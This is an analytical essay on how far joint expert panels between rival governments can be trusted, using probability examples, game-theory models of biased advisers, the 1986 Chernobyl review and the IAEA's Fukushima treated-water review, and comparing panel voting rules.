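The rival expert's likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 3.75, even though he is no less suspicious or competent. If the host's expert is as likely to say "safe" as before, the probability that the dam is safe when both approve it falls from 0.97 to 0.91. The chance that they have approved an unsafe dam therefore triples, from 3 to 9 per cent.

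More signatures do not solve the problem. If three exposed countries each had an equally sceptical expert, and the experts' errors were independent, three approvals would have a combined ratio of 1,728 (12 × 12 × 12). If all three rely on the host's data, the combined ratio is just under 5. It can never exceed 5, however many experts join, because one time in five they all see the same misleading records. Exceeding that limit requires new data, such as a fresh core drilled from the foundation.

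The joint figure also assumes that the two experts' statements are independent given the dam's true condition. Among unsafe dams, one expert's approval must not make the other's more likely, and the same must hold among safe dams. Panel members constantly break this assumption because they read one another's drafts and sign a single text. Some forms of dependence barely change the result. If the rival's expert never said "safe" unless the host's expert did too, the joint ratio would be 12 instead of 14.25, and the chance of safety would still round to 0.97. A hidden defect weakens the conclusion more because it misleads the rival's expert, whose approval supplied most of the evidence.

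Something similar happened in August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, when a Soviet delegation led by the scientist Valery Legasov explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. The foreign experts got their detailed information from the Soviet experts, according to a document the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued after the meeting. The record of the Soviet submission, *Information on the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station*, lists Soviet institutes and state bodies as the suppliers of the material, including the Kurchatov Institute, which had helped develop this type of reactor.

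The Soviet experts and the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group then prepared an agreed account, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Legasov's version formed the basis of this report. The report acknowledged weaknesses in the reactor, including a tendency to gain power as its cooling water turned to steam, but mainly blamed the operators for flagrantly breaking the rules.

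New information emerged over the next six years, and the advisory group revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl accident* (1992). The group stood by its general conclusions, according to the IAEA, but gave more weight to the reactor's physical characteristics, which had made the unstable behaviour possible. The foreign experts' agreement in 1986 had been weak evidence on this point because they had no measurements of their own from the plant.

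Western nuclear professionals may also have been less opposed to the Soviet account than Cold War politics would suggest. Nuclear Engineering International describes them as hard-pressed to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen at home. They stressed how different the Soviet reactor was and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. Even enemies can want the same answer to a particular question, and then their agreement on it proves little. The Vienna meeting explained an accident and did not certify a reactor, but a certifying panel that relied on its host's records could make the same error.

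### Pressure to sign and wording anyone could sign

A government may order its expert to sign regardless of the facts, perhaps because it wants a loan or a trade deal from the host. The expert is then equally likely to sign for a safe dam and an unsafe one, so his ratio is 1. In the example, the joint figure falls back to 0.73, the figure for the host's word alone.

Even a small chance that the rival was ordered to sign makes his signature much weaker evidence. If there is one chance in ten that he must sign regardless of what he finds, he approves a safe dam with probability 0.64 and an unsafe one with probability 0.145. The ratio of the two drops from 12 to 4.4, and the joint figure drops to 0.92. Pressure to refuse does not weaken his signature in this way. If his government orders him to refuse half the time, whatever he finds, he approves a safe dam with probability 0.30 and an unsafe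 one with probability 0.025, so the ratio is still 12. He signs less often, and his refusal means less than before. Readers of a joint report should therefore worry more about what the exposed party stood to gain by signing than about how hostile it was.

Vague wording similarly weakens a signature as evidence. Suppose the panel replaces "the dam meets the standard" with "the design takes account of international practice", and the rival's expert would sign this with probability 0.95 if the dam were safe and 0.90 if it were not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.06, and the joint figure is just under 0.75. Drafters who need every member's signature will be tempted to use such wording, but the easier a text is to sign when the dam is unsafe, the less informative the signatures are. The Nile report is most useful as evidence where the panel members committed themselves to something specific,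 such as their criticism of the strength values for the rock.

Readers can reasonably disagree about how much evidence a signature provides, because that depends on what each believes about the signer. A citizen who thinks her government's expert took a bribe should learn nothing from his approval. A distrusted source can even move people away from the view it argues for. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, start from studies in which negative information about a candidate strengthened voters' good opinion of him. Some researchers treat this as irrational, but Cohen and colleagues describe conditions under which it can also arise in a model of rational choice. They study elections, but criticism of a dam by a group that the public believes a rival is paying could plausibly have the same effect.

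### Whose advice is worth having

In *The Journal of Politics* in 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that, under certain reasonable conditions, a rational decision-maker with imperfect advice should prefer advisers who already lean her way, even if their advice is no easier to get and she takes no pleasure in hearing it. The invented dam shows why. Suppose the exposed government will accept the dam only if the chance of safety is above 0.90. The host's expert cannot change its mind, because the chance is only 0.73 if he approves and 0.37 if he warns against the dam. Its own sceptical expert can, because his approval raises the chance to 0.97. Now suppose the host will stop building only if the chance falls below 0.40. A warning from its own expert will stop it, because that lowers the chance to 0.37, whereas a refusal from the rival's expert only lowers it to 0.50.

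Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's model to foreign policy. She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the harm a proposal would do, and that a neutral adviser cannot give this warning. The claim about neutral advisers seems too strong. A neutral expert who was right nine times in ten about the invented dam would move the chance to either 0.95 or 0.21, which is enough to change either government's decision. A biased adviser is a good substitute when no neutral expert is that accurate, or when neither side would believe one.

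Calvert's model fits a distant reader who must interpret signatures, and the dam example likewise treats experts as people who say "safe" with fixed probabilities. It does not explain why an expert would tell the truth if lying could get his government a better result.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, build on Calvert but let the adviser choose his message to suit himself. A project is worth a + e to him. Here a is his leaning for or against it, and e is its quality, which only he can observe and which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −t and t. He recommends the project when a + e is positive. His recommendation therefore tells others that e lies between −a and t, an average of:

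(t − a) ÷ 2

The more an adviser dislikes the project, the better it has to be before he will recommend it. Suppose t is 1. A recommendation from an enthusiast with a leaning of 0.5 then implies an average quality of 0.25, while one from a sceptic with a leaning of −0.5 implies 0.75. If the project needs the approval of a parliament with a leaning of −0.4, only the sceptic's recommendation will persuade it. But the sceptic recommends the project only a quarter of the time, compared with three-quarters for the enthusiast. Letterie and Swank conclude that a policymaker who wants information for herself should consult someone who leans as she does, and that one who needs to persuade others may have to choose an adviser whose leaning is closer to theirs.

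If a neighbouring country takes the place of the parliament, the model may explain why a host would propose a joint panel, as Ethiopia did. The host accepts a lower chance of approval because approval from a sceptic will persuade more people. The comparison is loose because a neighbour usually has no vote on the project and the host does not choose the neighbour's experts. In the model, an adviser can also be too hostile to be useful. If his leaning is below −t, he would oppose even the best possible project, so nobody learns anything from his opposition. An exposed party that expects to lose water even if the dam is perfectly sound may be close to that limit.

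### Can opponents force the facts out?

Dam engineers can often prove a claim by producing a test result, which the advisers in Letterie and Swank's model cannot do. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine the common belief that competition between interested parties who supply verifiable information brings out all the relevant facts. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition. She can treat any missing result as a bad one, so a host with a tolerable result does better to show it. If she lacks that knowledge, competition is generally not enough to bring out all the facts. But it can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side wants to reveal what the other would like to hide.

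Milgrom and Roberts' result applies to a joint panel only if the opponent has the facts. Vaccari (2023), writing in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, gives the conditions as parties who are well informed and have too much to lose from misreporting. An exposed party's engineer would gladly publish a damning rock test, but can't if the host has the only copy. The result therefore fits a panel with full access to the site and its records. Without that access, the panel has to rely on treating silence as bad news.

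A host can defeat that approach if it could plausibly have no result to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether he is hiding a bad result or has none. As an invented example, suppose the rock under a dam has a 0.70 chance of being strong enough, the host has a conclusive test result 80 per cent of the time, and it publishes only good results. Silence would reveal that the rock had failed if the panel knew that a conclusive result existed. Because the panel does not know this, silence still leaves a 0.32 chance that the rock is strong enough (0.14 ÷ 0.44), so a host with a failed test looks better than it should. A panel can prevent this by first finding out which tests the host has run and then asking for the results.

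*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) describes the setup closest to a joint panel. A decision-maker consults two biased experts, one after the other, and neither can prove what he says. She gains nothing from the second expert if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Simple consultation never reveals everything they know, though a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may. This is a good argument for seating opponents on the same panel and letting them answer each other in writing. However, Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts are perfectly informed. The rival's expert on a safety panel knows only what he has seen, so he may be unable to rebut a false claim about a tunnel he never entered. In practice, a second expert with the same bias can be useful if he has noticed something the first missed.

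Well-informed experts are often biased, as a host's engineers are. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult a well-informed adviser with a strong bias, a less informed one who shares her aims, or both. They find that as the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to stop consulting the other adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she replaces the informed adviser. An exposed party on a joint panel rarely has either option. It cannot replace the host's engineers, since nobody else knows the system as well, and it is unlikely to agree to withdraw its own experts to encourage the engineers to be frank.

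### Why a neutral may not be believed

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) gives a reason to doubt that outside members would remedy bias, using a model of mediation between states. One state has something it wants to keep and does not know whether its opponent would fight for it. A mediator has some information about the opponent's resolve. If she reports that the opponent is determined rather than weak, the state offers more and the risk of war is lower. A mediator who has no preference between settlements and only wants to avoid war will therefore call the opponent determined whatever she believes, and the state, knowing this, will ignore her.

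In Kydd's model, a mediator is credible only if she favours the state she is advising, because she would then say so if it could safely concede less. But if she is so biased that she opposes every concession more strongly than the state does, she would lie to prevent one.

Kydd's two opening cases support only part of this theory. In 1982 the American mediator Alexander Haig warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Serbia of a NATO invasion, and Serbia gave way. Haig admitted that he sympathised with Britain, so his failure shows the weakness of a mediator who favours the other side and does not test the claim about neutral mediators. Kydd also cites a scholar who doubts that Russia was still on Serbia's side or that the invasion threat mattered.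 A study by Regan provides better evidence. It found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones, though this is a correlation across many kinds of intervention.

On a safety panel, the equivalent of Kydd's neutral mediator is an outside expert who wants the two governments to settle their quarrel. She has a reason to call the dam safe even if she has doubts, so the exposed party has reason to discount her word. That party would more readily believe an expert who cared about the people downstream but was willing to approve a sound dam.

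The comparison fails in two ways. Kydd's neutral mediator misleads because she wants a deal. Kydd accepts that a speaker who does not care about the outcome at all, like a stranger asked for the time, has no reason to lie, and an engineer with no stake in a settlement may be equally indifferent. He also assumes that speakers risk nothing by what they say, whereas an engineer who approves a bad dam can lose her reputation when another expert checks her calculations or the dam fails. His warning therefore applies most strongly to outside experts employed by someone who wants an agreement, such as a bank that will finance the dam once the neighbours stop objecting.

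## Which standard applies and whose risk is counted

In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that Japan's plan to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant met international safety standards. China rejected the report within days, and experts advising the Pacific island states objected too. The critics doubted some of the radiation estimates, but much of their case was about questions the agency had left to Japan, such as whether the water needed to go into the sea.

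The plant's reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Water that cools the melted fuel becomes radioactive, and groundwater keeps adding to the volume. By 2023 the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was storing more than 1.3 million tonnes in about 1,000 tanks. Its treatment system, ALPS, removes most of the radioactive substances but cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is part of the water molecule. TEPCO therefore dilutes the treated water with seawater and discharges it through a tunnel one kilometre long.

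### A task force with members from the exposed countries

Japan chose the sea release in April 2021 and then asked the IAEA to review its safety. Japan and the agency agreed the terms of reference in July. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, set up a task force of agency staff and eleven outside experts from Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, France, the Marshall Islands, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam. The IAEA (2021) reported that Grossi had wanted expertise from countries in the region as well as "the best and brightest". It also stated that members would report to him and would not represent their countries.

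The IAEA task force fell between a neutral expert and a joint panel. Experts from exposed countries took part, but they did not speak for their governments. A senior agency official chaired the group, and the final report presented its conclusions as the agency's own. The inclusion of a Chinese expert therefore does not show that the expert agreed with the conclusions, whereas Egypt's two experts signed the Nile panel's text.

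The Pacific Islands Forum, the regional body of the Pacific states, appointed its own panel. The Forum's *Japanese Discharge of Nuclear Wastewater* (2023) explains that it wanted a second perspective because the IAEA's main objective is to promote nuclear energy. That description is incomplete because, under its statute, the agency must also set safety standards, but an organisation with both tasks has a reason to want a nuclear clean-up to go smoothly. The Forum's panel had the opposite weakness, since only the exposed side had chosen it. The Forum's *Expert Panel Memorandum Summarizing Our Views* (August 2022) called the decision to build the discharge equipment "premature at best".

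### The limits and the dose figures

Two kinds of numerical limit apply to the release. The first concerns the water. Before each discharge TEPCO mixes the contents of ten tanks, takes a sample and measures the radioactive substances in it. For each substance other than tritium, it divides the concentration, C, by the legal limit, L, and adds up the results:

C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ < 1

Water containing three substances, each at half its limit, would fail this test because the sum is 1.5. Tritium has a separate limit of 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per litre after dilution, about a seventh of the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water. People's Daily Online's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026) reports that a recent batch of 7,800 tonnes held about 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium. That is roughly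 180,000 becquerels per litre, so TEPCO had to dilute the water about 120-fold.

The second kind of limit is on the dose people receive, measured in millisieverts, a unit that accounts for how much harm different kinds of radiation do to the body. Japan's regulator set a ceiling of 0.05 millisieverts a year for the release. TEPCO calculated that an adult who ate a lot of local seafood would receive about 0.00003 millisieverts a year from the release, less than a thousandth of that ceiling. The Government of Japan's *Note on the dialogue between Japan and the PIF Expert Panel* (2023) puts the expected dose at about a thousandth of that from one dental X-ray. Based on such figures, the IAEA found that the discharge would have "a negligible radiological impact on people and the environment".

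"Negligible" is a judgement, though an easy one given the margin below the ceiling. Someone also had to decide whose dose to count. A population average would hide the higher doses of people who eat the most fish, so the IAEA's *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment* uses a "representative person", whose dose is typical of the more highly exposed individuals. TEPCO considered one adult who ate 58 grams of fish a day, which is the average, and another who ate 190 grams, which is the average plus two standard deviations. The higher figure is more cautious than the average but is not the worst case. TEPCO estimated that the seafood dose could rise by about a fifth if an adult caught a tenth of his seafood close to the plant.

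The criterion for accidents is a dose of 5 millisieverts, 100 times the annual ceiling for normal discharges. TEPCO modelled two accidents, a pipe leaking undiluted water unnoticed for 20 days and the sudden rupture of 30 tanks. The leak gave a dose of at most 0.0003 millisieverts, and the rupture gave up to 0.01 for an adult and less than 0.02 for a child. These are the doses if an accident happens, and they don't account for how likely one is.

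Four members of the Pacific Islands Forum Independent Expert Panel (2023) criticized the science behind the dose estimates. They accused TEPCO of sampling the tanks insufficiently and with bias. They also argued that its experiments did not account for how radioactive substances build up through a food web, because TEPCO fed its test fish commercial pellets instead of contaminated worms and shellfish. TEPCO had turned down the panel's offers to design better experiments. It had allowed for tritium bound into organic molecules, which stays in the body longer than tritium in water, but had used a factor meant for drinking water.

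These are reasonable criticisms of a study that its sponsor described as meeting "the highest international standards". They do not overturn the main result, because the true dose would reach the ceiling only if the estimate were too low by a factor of more than 1,000. The four experts' letter gives no figure for how much their corrections would add. Tritium also contributes only a few per cent of the estimated dose, most of which comes from other substances such as iodine-129 and carbon-14. TEPCO counted iron-55 and selenium-79 even though it had never detected them, assuming that they were present at the lowest level its methods could detect. The criticism of the sampling is harder to dismiss, because every later step depends on knowing what is in the tanks.

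### The decision left to Japan

In addition to numerical limits, the IAEA's safety principles require "justification", which means showing that an activity does more good than harm overall. Under its guidance, this includes economic, social and environmental effects, and radiation may be only a small part of the harm. A physicist can check doses against the limits, but someone must also weigh the benefits of a cleaner site in Fukushima against fishermen's loss of customers.

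The agency left that decision to Japan. In the report's foreword, Grossi called the release a national decision and said the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement". Arjun Makhijani, a member of the Forum's panel, told RNZ (2023) that the agency had "abandoned its responsibility" by not reviewing justification. The complaint has some force, because the agency announced that Japan's approach was consistent with the relevant safety standards, and a reader who knew that those standards include justification could easily assume that the agency had reviewed it.

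Japan had set out its reasoning a few days before the report appeared. Under one IAEA guide, justification applies to a whole practice and not to individual aspects of it, "such as discharges". The Government of Japan therefore weighed the decommissioning of the plant as a whole. It concluded that the discharges were essential to rebuilding the region, and it expected them to harm nobody. The guide supports this approach, but the approach makes the test very easy to pass. Hardly anyone opposes dismantling a ruined nuclear plant, so almost any step in the process could count as justified.

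The four experts accepted this framing for the sake of argument and answered that another method would serve decommissioning better. TEPCO could treat the water as planned and then use it, undiluted, to make concrete for tsunami barriers and other structures that people seldom touch. The particles that tritium emits travel only a few microns in concrete. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about 97 per cent would be gone after 60 years. The experts claimed that this method would also empty the tanks in much less time than the roughly thirty years TEPCO planned.

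According to the experts, Japan replied informally that the water was too salty and that some would evaporate while the concrete was being made. The experts thought both problems were minor or solvable. Evaporation seems the more serious, because tritium that escapes as vapour is not trapped in the concrete. Japan also said it had already considered a concrete option. The experts replied that the option TEPCO examined in 2016 was different and that they would have rejected it too.

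The dispute matters because radiation safety standards also require "optimisation", keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. A dose far below the ceiling can still fail that requirement if a reasonable alternative would give a lower one. The IAEA's *Report 2 Review Mission to NRA*, on the work of Japan's nuclear regulator, records that the mission focused on the approach Japan had already chosen, controlled discharge to the sea. Comparing that approach with other methods was not the task force's job. Because the IAEA applies its standards to a country's activities at that country's request, Japan had great influence over what the reviewers compared.

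### China's objections and the replies

China objected to both the mandate and the experts. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that, because of its limited mandate, the agency had not reviewed the justification for the release or the long-term effectiveness of Japan's purification equipment. The ministry said the report should therefore not serve as a "shield" for the discharge. China Daily (2023) reported that an official of the China Atomic Energy Authority also accused Japan of deliberately restricting the task force. The documents confirm that the scope was narrow but do not show why Japan wanted it that way. A government with nothing to hide may also ask only how to carry out a policy safely once it has chosen one.

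The Chinese member of the task force, Liu Senlin of the China Institute of Atomic Energy, said publicly that he was disappointed. He complained that the agency had released the report without consulting the experts enough (Global Times, *Chinese expert of IAEA working group disappointed over hastily released IAEA report*, 2023). Bela's *Nuclear experts named in Fukushima waste water report not fully consulted* reports that he also said the experts had reached no consensus, and that measures that met today's standards might not meet those in force 30 years later.

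Grossi was not entirely consistent about whether the experts disagreed. The Korea Times' *IAEA chief Grossi nods to discord among its Fukushima report experts* (2023) reports that he acknowledged in an interview that one or two experts might have had concerns, but called the published report "scientifically impeccable". The next day he gave another interview in Seoul, which Korea JoongAng Daily headlined *IAEA chief says no disagreement among Fukushima report experts*. Both accounts could be true if an expert raised a concern and later dropped it, but Liu's statements make that unlikely in his case.

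Liu complained through state media in a country whose government opposed the release, so a reader should discount what he said about the science. His claim about the drafting is a different matter, because the agency could have answered it by publishing each outside expert's agreement or dissent. His point about changing standards is sound, though it applies to any project that lasts for decades. The agency's answer to that problem was to stay. It opened an office at the plant, and its task force continued to review the discharge after it began. On 30 April 2026 it published the report of its fifth such mission, which reached the same conclusion as the earlier ones, according to METI's *The IAEA Published a Report on its Fifth Review Mission* (2026). (METI is Japan's economy ministry.)

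Other exposed parties reacted differently to the same report. Islands Business' *Seoul back Fukushima water plan, PIF panelist hits back at IAEA decision* reported South Korea's support for the plan, but protesters met Grossi when he landed there. A government's approval or rejection can't be taken as the view of the people it represents.

### Shared sampling and the seafood ban

Japan began the discharge on 24 August 2023, and China banned all Japanese seafood the same day. China had been Japan's largest foreign customer for marine products. *Japan's Marine Product Exports in 2024* reports that sales to China fell from ¥87.1 billion in 2022 to ¥6.1 billion in 2024, when Japan sold it only non-food items such as pearls and ornamental carp. Japan's total marine exports fell by ¥26.4 billion over the same period, so other markets had made up about two-thirds of the loss.

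A 2024 arrangement opened the IAEA's sampling to laboratories from China and other countries. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA confirms Fukushima water safety* describes these "Additional Measures", in which experts collect seawater near the plant, select fish and take treated water before dilution, and laboratories from outside Japan analyse the samples. The arrangement removed one of China's reasons for doubt, since Chinese scientists no longer had to rely on TEPCO's measurements, but it did not reopen the choice between releasing the water into the sea and setting it in concrete.

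China partly lifted the ban in 2025. Its customs authority explained that international monitoring and China's own sampling had found nothing abnormal, according to TRT World's *China partially lifts ban on seafood imports from Japan*. Products from ten prefectures, including Fukushima and Tokyo, remained banned, and exporters had to supply a certificate of inspection for radioactive materials.

China halted the trade again in November 2025, soon after it had resumed. Jiji Press' *15 years on* attributes the halt to Chinese anger at remarks by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, about a possible conflict over Taiwan. A Chinese spokesperson said the Chinese people were very unhappy with Japan and there would be no market for its seafood even if imports resumed. Jiji adds that Beijing had long adjusted its import policy according to its relations with Japan.

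China stayed in the sampling programme. In early December 2025 the China Institute for Radiation Protection was among the laboratories listed to analyse samples from the 17th batch, along with South Korean, Russian and Swiss institutes (Energy Jobline, 2025). In February 2026 Chinese representatives helped select seafood landed at a port in Fukushima prefecture. According to the news site AiSeek (*IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026*, 2026), the IAEA announced in November 2026 that the laboratories' results were consistent with its 2023 conclusions.

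China's import decisions are weak evidence of whether its government believes the IAEA. The 2023 ban began when the discharge did, so fear of the water, or at least public fear of it, may have been part of the reason. China gave a scientific explanation when it reopened imports in 2025, but its relations with Tokyo had also improved. It halted imports again that November after a quarrel about Taiwan, while Chinese scientists kept testing the same water. If a government would stop imports during such a quarrel whether or not it thought the fish was safe, the likelihood ratio of the decision is close to 1. The laboratories' published results are much better evidence about the water, though they cannot show what officials in Beijing privately think.

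By late October 2026 TEPCO had completed 24 rounds of discharge and begun the 25th. Chinese state media still called the water "nuclear-contaminated" and the release unilateral. Three years of favourable measurements had not changed that description, and more measurements of the same kind seem unlikely to change it.

### Each exposed group needs its own finding

The task force encouraged TEPCO to extend its model of ocean currents, which covered 490 kilometres from north to south and 270 from east to west, to show clearly that doses in neighbouring countries would be negligible. TEPCO refused, arguing that tritium from the discharge would already be undetectable at the model's edge, so a larger model would add nothing of technical value. The task force accepted this.

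The science probably supports TEPCO. The highest tritium concentration at the edge of the modelled area was 0.00026 becquerels per litre, compared with an average of 0.056 in the ten-kilometre square around the plant. Someone who caught all their fish at the edge, and ate three times as much as TEPCO's heavy seafood eater, would receive about a seventieth of that person's dose (3 × 0.00026 ÷ 0.056), if the other radioactive substances were diluted as much as tritium. Palau, the nearest Pacific island state, is more than 3,000 kilometres away. But the people of Palau had asked about their own risk, and were given an inference from a calculation about someone in Japan. A calculation based on their own diet and waters would have taken only a page of arithmetic.

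A finding that the most exposed person is safe extends to everyone else only when the others face the same kind of harm in smaller amounts. Radiation from the discharge roughly fits that condition, but lost income does not. A fisherman can lose customers even if his catch is clean, because his income depends on what buyers believe. Similarly, a finding that the Nile dam's wall will stand would answer Sudan's main question but not Egypt's, which is about lost water.

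| Group | Radiation finding | Other losses | Gain from the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| People living near the plant | A direct estimate, far below the ceiling | Damage to the region's reputation | Progress in clearing the site and rebuilding |
| Japanese fishing communities | Covered by the estimate for heavy seafood eaters | Lost markets and lower prices for some products | A share in the region's recovery, and state support |
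| China and South Korea | An inference from the edge of the ocean model | A panic over salt in South Korea | None that Japan had to show |
| Pacific island states | The same inference | Possible damage to fishing and tourism | None that Japan had to show |

The last column was sharply disputed in 2023. A member of the Forum's panel argued that countries such as the Pacific states should receive some benefit, because the harm to them was not zero. Japan replied that the guidance concerns society overall and does not require a benefit for each country. In the letter from the Pacific Islands Forum Independent Expert Panel, the four experts asked whose society that was. They reasoned that if the whole Pacific region counted as one society, all its governments should share in the decision, and if it did not, Japan should consider each country separately.

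The two sides were applying different tests. If group i gains Bᵢ and suffers harm Hᵢ, Japan's test requires total gains to exceed total harm, ΣBᵢ > ΣHᵢ, while the experts' test requires that no group suffer a net loss, Bᵢ ≥ Hᵢ for every i. Suppose a project brings the host a gain of 100 and a harm of 10, and brings its neighbour no gain and a harm of 5. It passes Japan's test because total gains exceed total harm by 85, but it fails the experts' test because the neighbour is worse off.

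Neither test is satisfactory alone. Japan's test lets a host impose losses on others whenever the host itself calculates that its own gains are large enough. The experts' test would let a trivial harm block a valuable project, which amounts to the veto that the Lake Lanoux tribunal refused to give Spain. The experts' test also raises the question of whether harm caused by mistaken fear should count. The four experts counted the salt panic and the fishermen's opposition as evidence against Japan's claim that no harm was expected. The IAEA's guidance supports them to the extent that it includes economic and social effects. But if such losses always count, a government can frighten its own citizens and then cite the resulting harm as a reason to stop the project.

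Governments can blur the two tests in their promises. In June 2023 the Forum's Secretary General, Henry Puna, welcomed what he described as an assurance from Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, that the discharge would wait until "all parties agree that it is verifiably safe". Nepituno's *Japan's nuclear-contaminated water should be handled in a responsible way*, an opinion piece critical of Japan, quotes the statement. The IAEA reports that Kishida pledged in July never to approve a discharge that would harm the health of people in Japan or the world. The assurance, as Puna described it, required other parties' agreement, but Japan could judge for itself whether it had kept the July pledge. Japan started the discharge in August despite objections from China and the Forum's experts.

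Compensation can narrow the gap between the tests. In the example above, the host could pay its neighbour 5 and still be far better off. A panel cannot order such a payment, but it can report each group's expected losses separately so that the governments know what they are negotiating about.

The Fukushima case shows how difficult that is even within one country. The four experts noted that Japan's fishing community still opposed the release despite a reported offer of ¥50 billion. Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026) quotes Masanobu Sakamoto, head of the national fisheries federation, three years after the first discharge. He said that lost markets had not fully recovered and that the government's support was "insufficient for fishermen". Xinhua has an interest in reporting such complaints, but The Japan Times' *Three years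 on, Fukushima's fishers still deal with impact of treated water* (2026) also found that the region's fisheries were still waiting for long-term solutions.

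## Who sits on the panel and how it decides

Whoever sets up a panel chooses its members and its rules on voting and dissent before the experts begin work. These choices affect whether the panel can reach a finding and how much that finding is worth. The Fukushima report, for example, did not record dissent, so Liu Senlin's objections reached the public through the press.

### Members, money and dissent

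Rival governments have reason to want equal seats, since neither wants to be outvoted. When there are only two parties, a vote along national lines then ends in a tie. But whether seats are equal depends on who counts as a party. On the Nile panel, the two downstream countries, Egypt and Sudan, together had twice as many seats as Ethiopia. If Sudan's experts had sided with Ethiopia's, they would have outnumbered Egypt's.

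Outside members can break a tie, so the parties will care a lot about who picks them. For an inquiry commission under the Espoo Convention, each of the two states names one expert, and those two experts choose a third as president, who may not be a national, resident or employee of either state. If the two experts cannot agree within two months, either state can ask the head of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe to choose. Without that fallback, a state that didn't want a finding could reject every name.

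Officials can obtain records quickly and know what their governments will accept, but they take orders. Independent scientists are freer to change their minds, but few people know a complicated system well unless they have worked for its owner. Robert Cabana, who chairs the committee that advises NASA on the International Space Station, is a former astronaut and senior NASA manager who retired at the end of 2023. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS*, five of the committee's twelve members in November 2024 were former NASA astronauts. They understand the station and know their Russian counterparts personally, but an outsider might reasonably wonder how often they would contradict NASA.

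Money raises a similar worry. An expert who hopes the host will hire her again has a reason to please it. The Espoo rules normally split the cost equally between the parties, which removes this incentive but could be hard on a poor country that never wanted the project. A party could also stop the work by withholding payment, which the parties could prevent by paying into a fund before the study begins.

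Under the same rules, the commission decides by majority and includes any dissenting view in its final decision. A panel that publishes dissent has less need to weaken its text until everyone can sign it, and readers can see what the minority objected to. But a government's expert who might have compromised in private may feel obliged to object in public.

### Four voting rules

Suppose a panel has two members from each of three parties. In this invented example, each member independently accepts a finding of safety with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe.

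If each of the six members independently accepts a safe system 90 per cent of the time, a panel that requires unanimity approves it only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). Requiring only four votes raises this to 98 per cent, but two parties can then approve a system without the third, which may be the party living below the dam. A rule that requires at least one vote from each party prevents this. Both of a party's members refuse a safe system only 1 per cent of the time (0.1²), so under this rule the panel approves it 97 per cent of the time (0.99³).

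Under this rule, however, three votes of six can be enough, and the panel approves an unsafe system nearly 5 per cent of the time. Requiring four votes, including at least one from each party, reduces that to 1.4 per cent, and the panel still approves a safe system 96 per cent of the time.

| Votes needed | Independent members: safe system approved | Independent members: unsafe system approved | Instructed members: safe system approved | Instructed members: unsafe system approved |
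|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 53% | 0.006% | 73% | 0.8% |
| Any four | 98% | 1.7% | 97% | 10% |
| One from each party | 97% | 4.7% | 73% | 0.8% |
| Four, with one from each party | 96% | 1.4% | 73% | 0.8% |

The last two columns assume that each government tells both of its members how to vote, so the six members cast only three independent votes. If each government accepts a safe system with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, the panel unanimously approves a safe system more often than before (0.9³, or 73 per cent), because fewer people can independently refuse. For the same reason, the chance of approving an unsafe system rises from 0.006 to 0.8 per cent, which makes unanimity a much weaker safeguard.

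When governments instruct their members, the rule requiring at least one vote from each party also gives every government a veto. The rule works well with independent members because a party's second expert may be persuaded when the first is not, but the second seat adds nothing if both experts take orders from the same ministry. Members can also be dependent without orders. Two engineers from one agency have probably read the same briefing and will need the same director's approval for their next promotion. A panel's founders can reduce this dependence by choosing a party's two members from different institutions and giving them fixed terms that their government cannot cut short.

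### How unanimity changes votes

The figures for independent members assume that each votes on her own judgement whatever the voting rule. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer challenged that assumption for juries in the *American Political Science Review* in 1998. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote to convict changes the verdict only if all the others also vote to convict. A juror with doubts should therefore suppose that everyone else is convinced, and may conclude that her doubts are probably mistaken.

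The same reasoning applies to a panel whose members all want the right answer. Suppose each of the six starts out 70 per cent confident that a dam is safe, and wants to approve it only if the chance is above 90 per cent. Each member's examination clears a safe dam 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent of the time. One member's examination leaves her doubtful, which divides the odds that the dam is safe by 8 (0.8 ÷ 0.1). If the other five sign honestly, their signatures multiply the odds by 1,845 (4.5⁵, since 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5). Together, these changes raise the odds from 2.33 to about 538. A 90 per cent chance corresponds to odds of 9, so she should sign.

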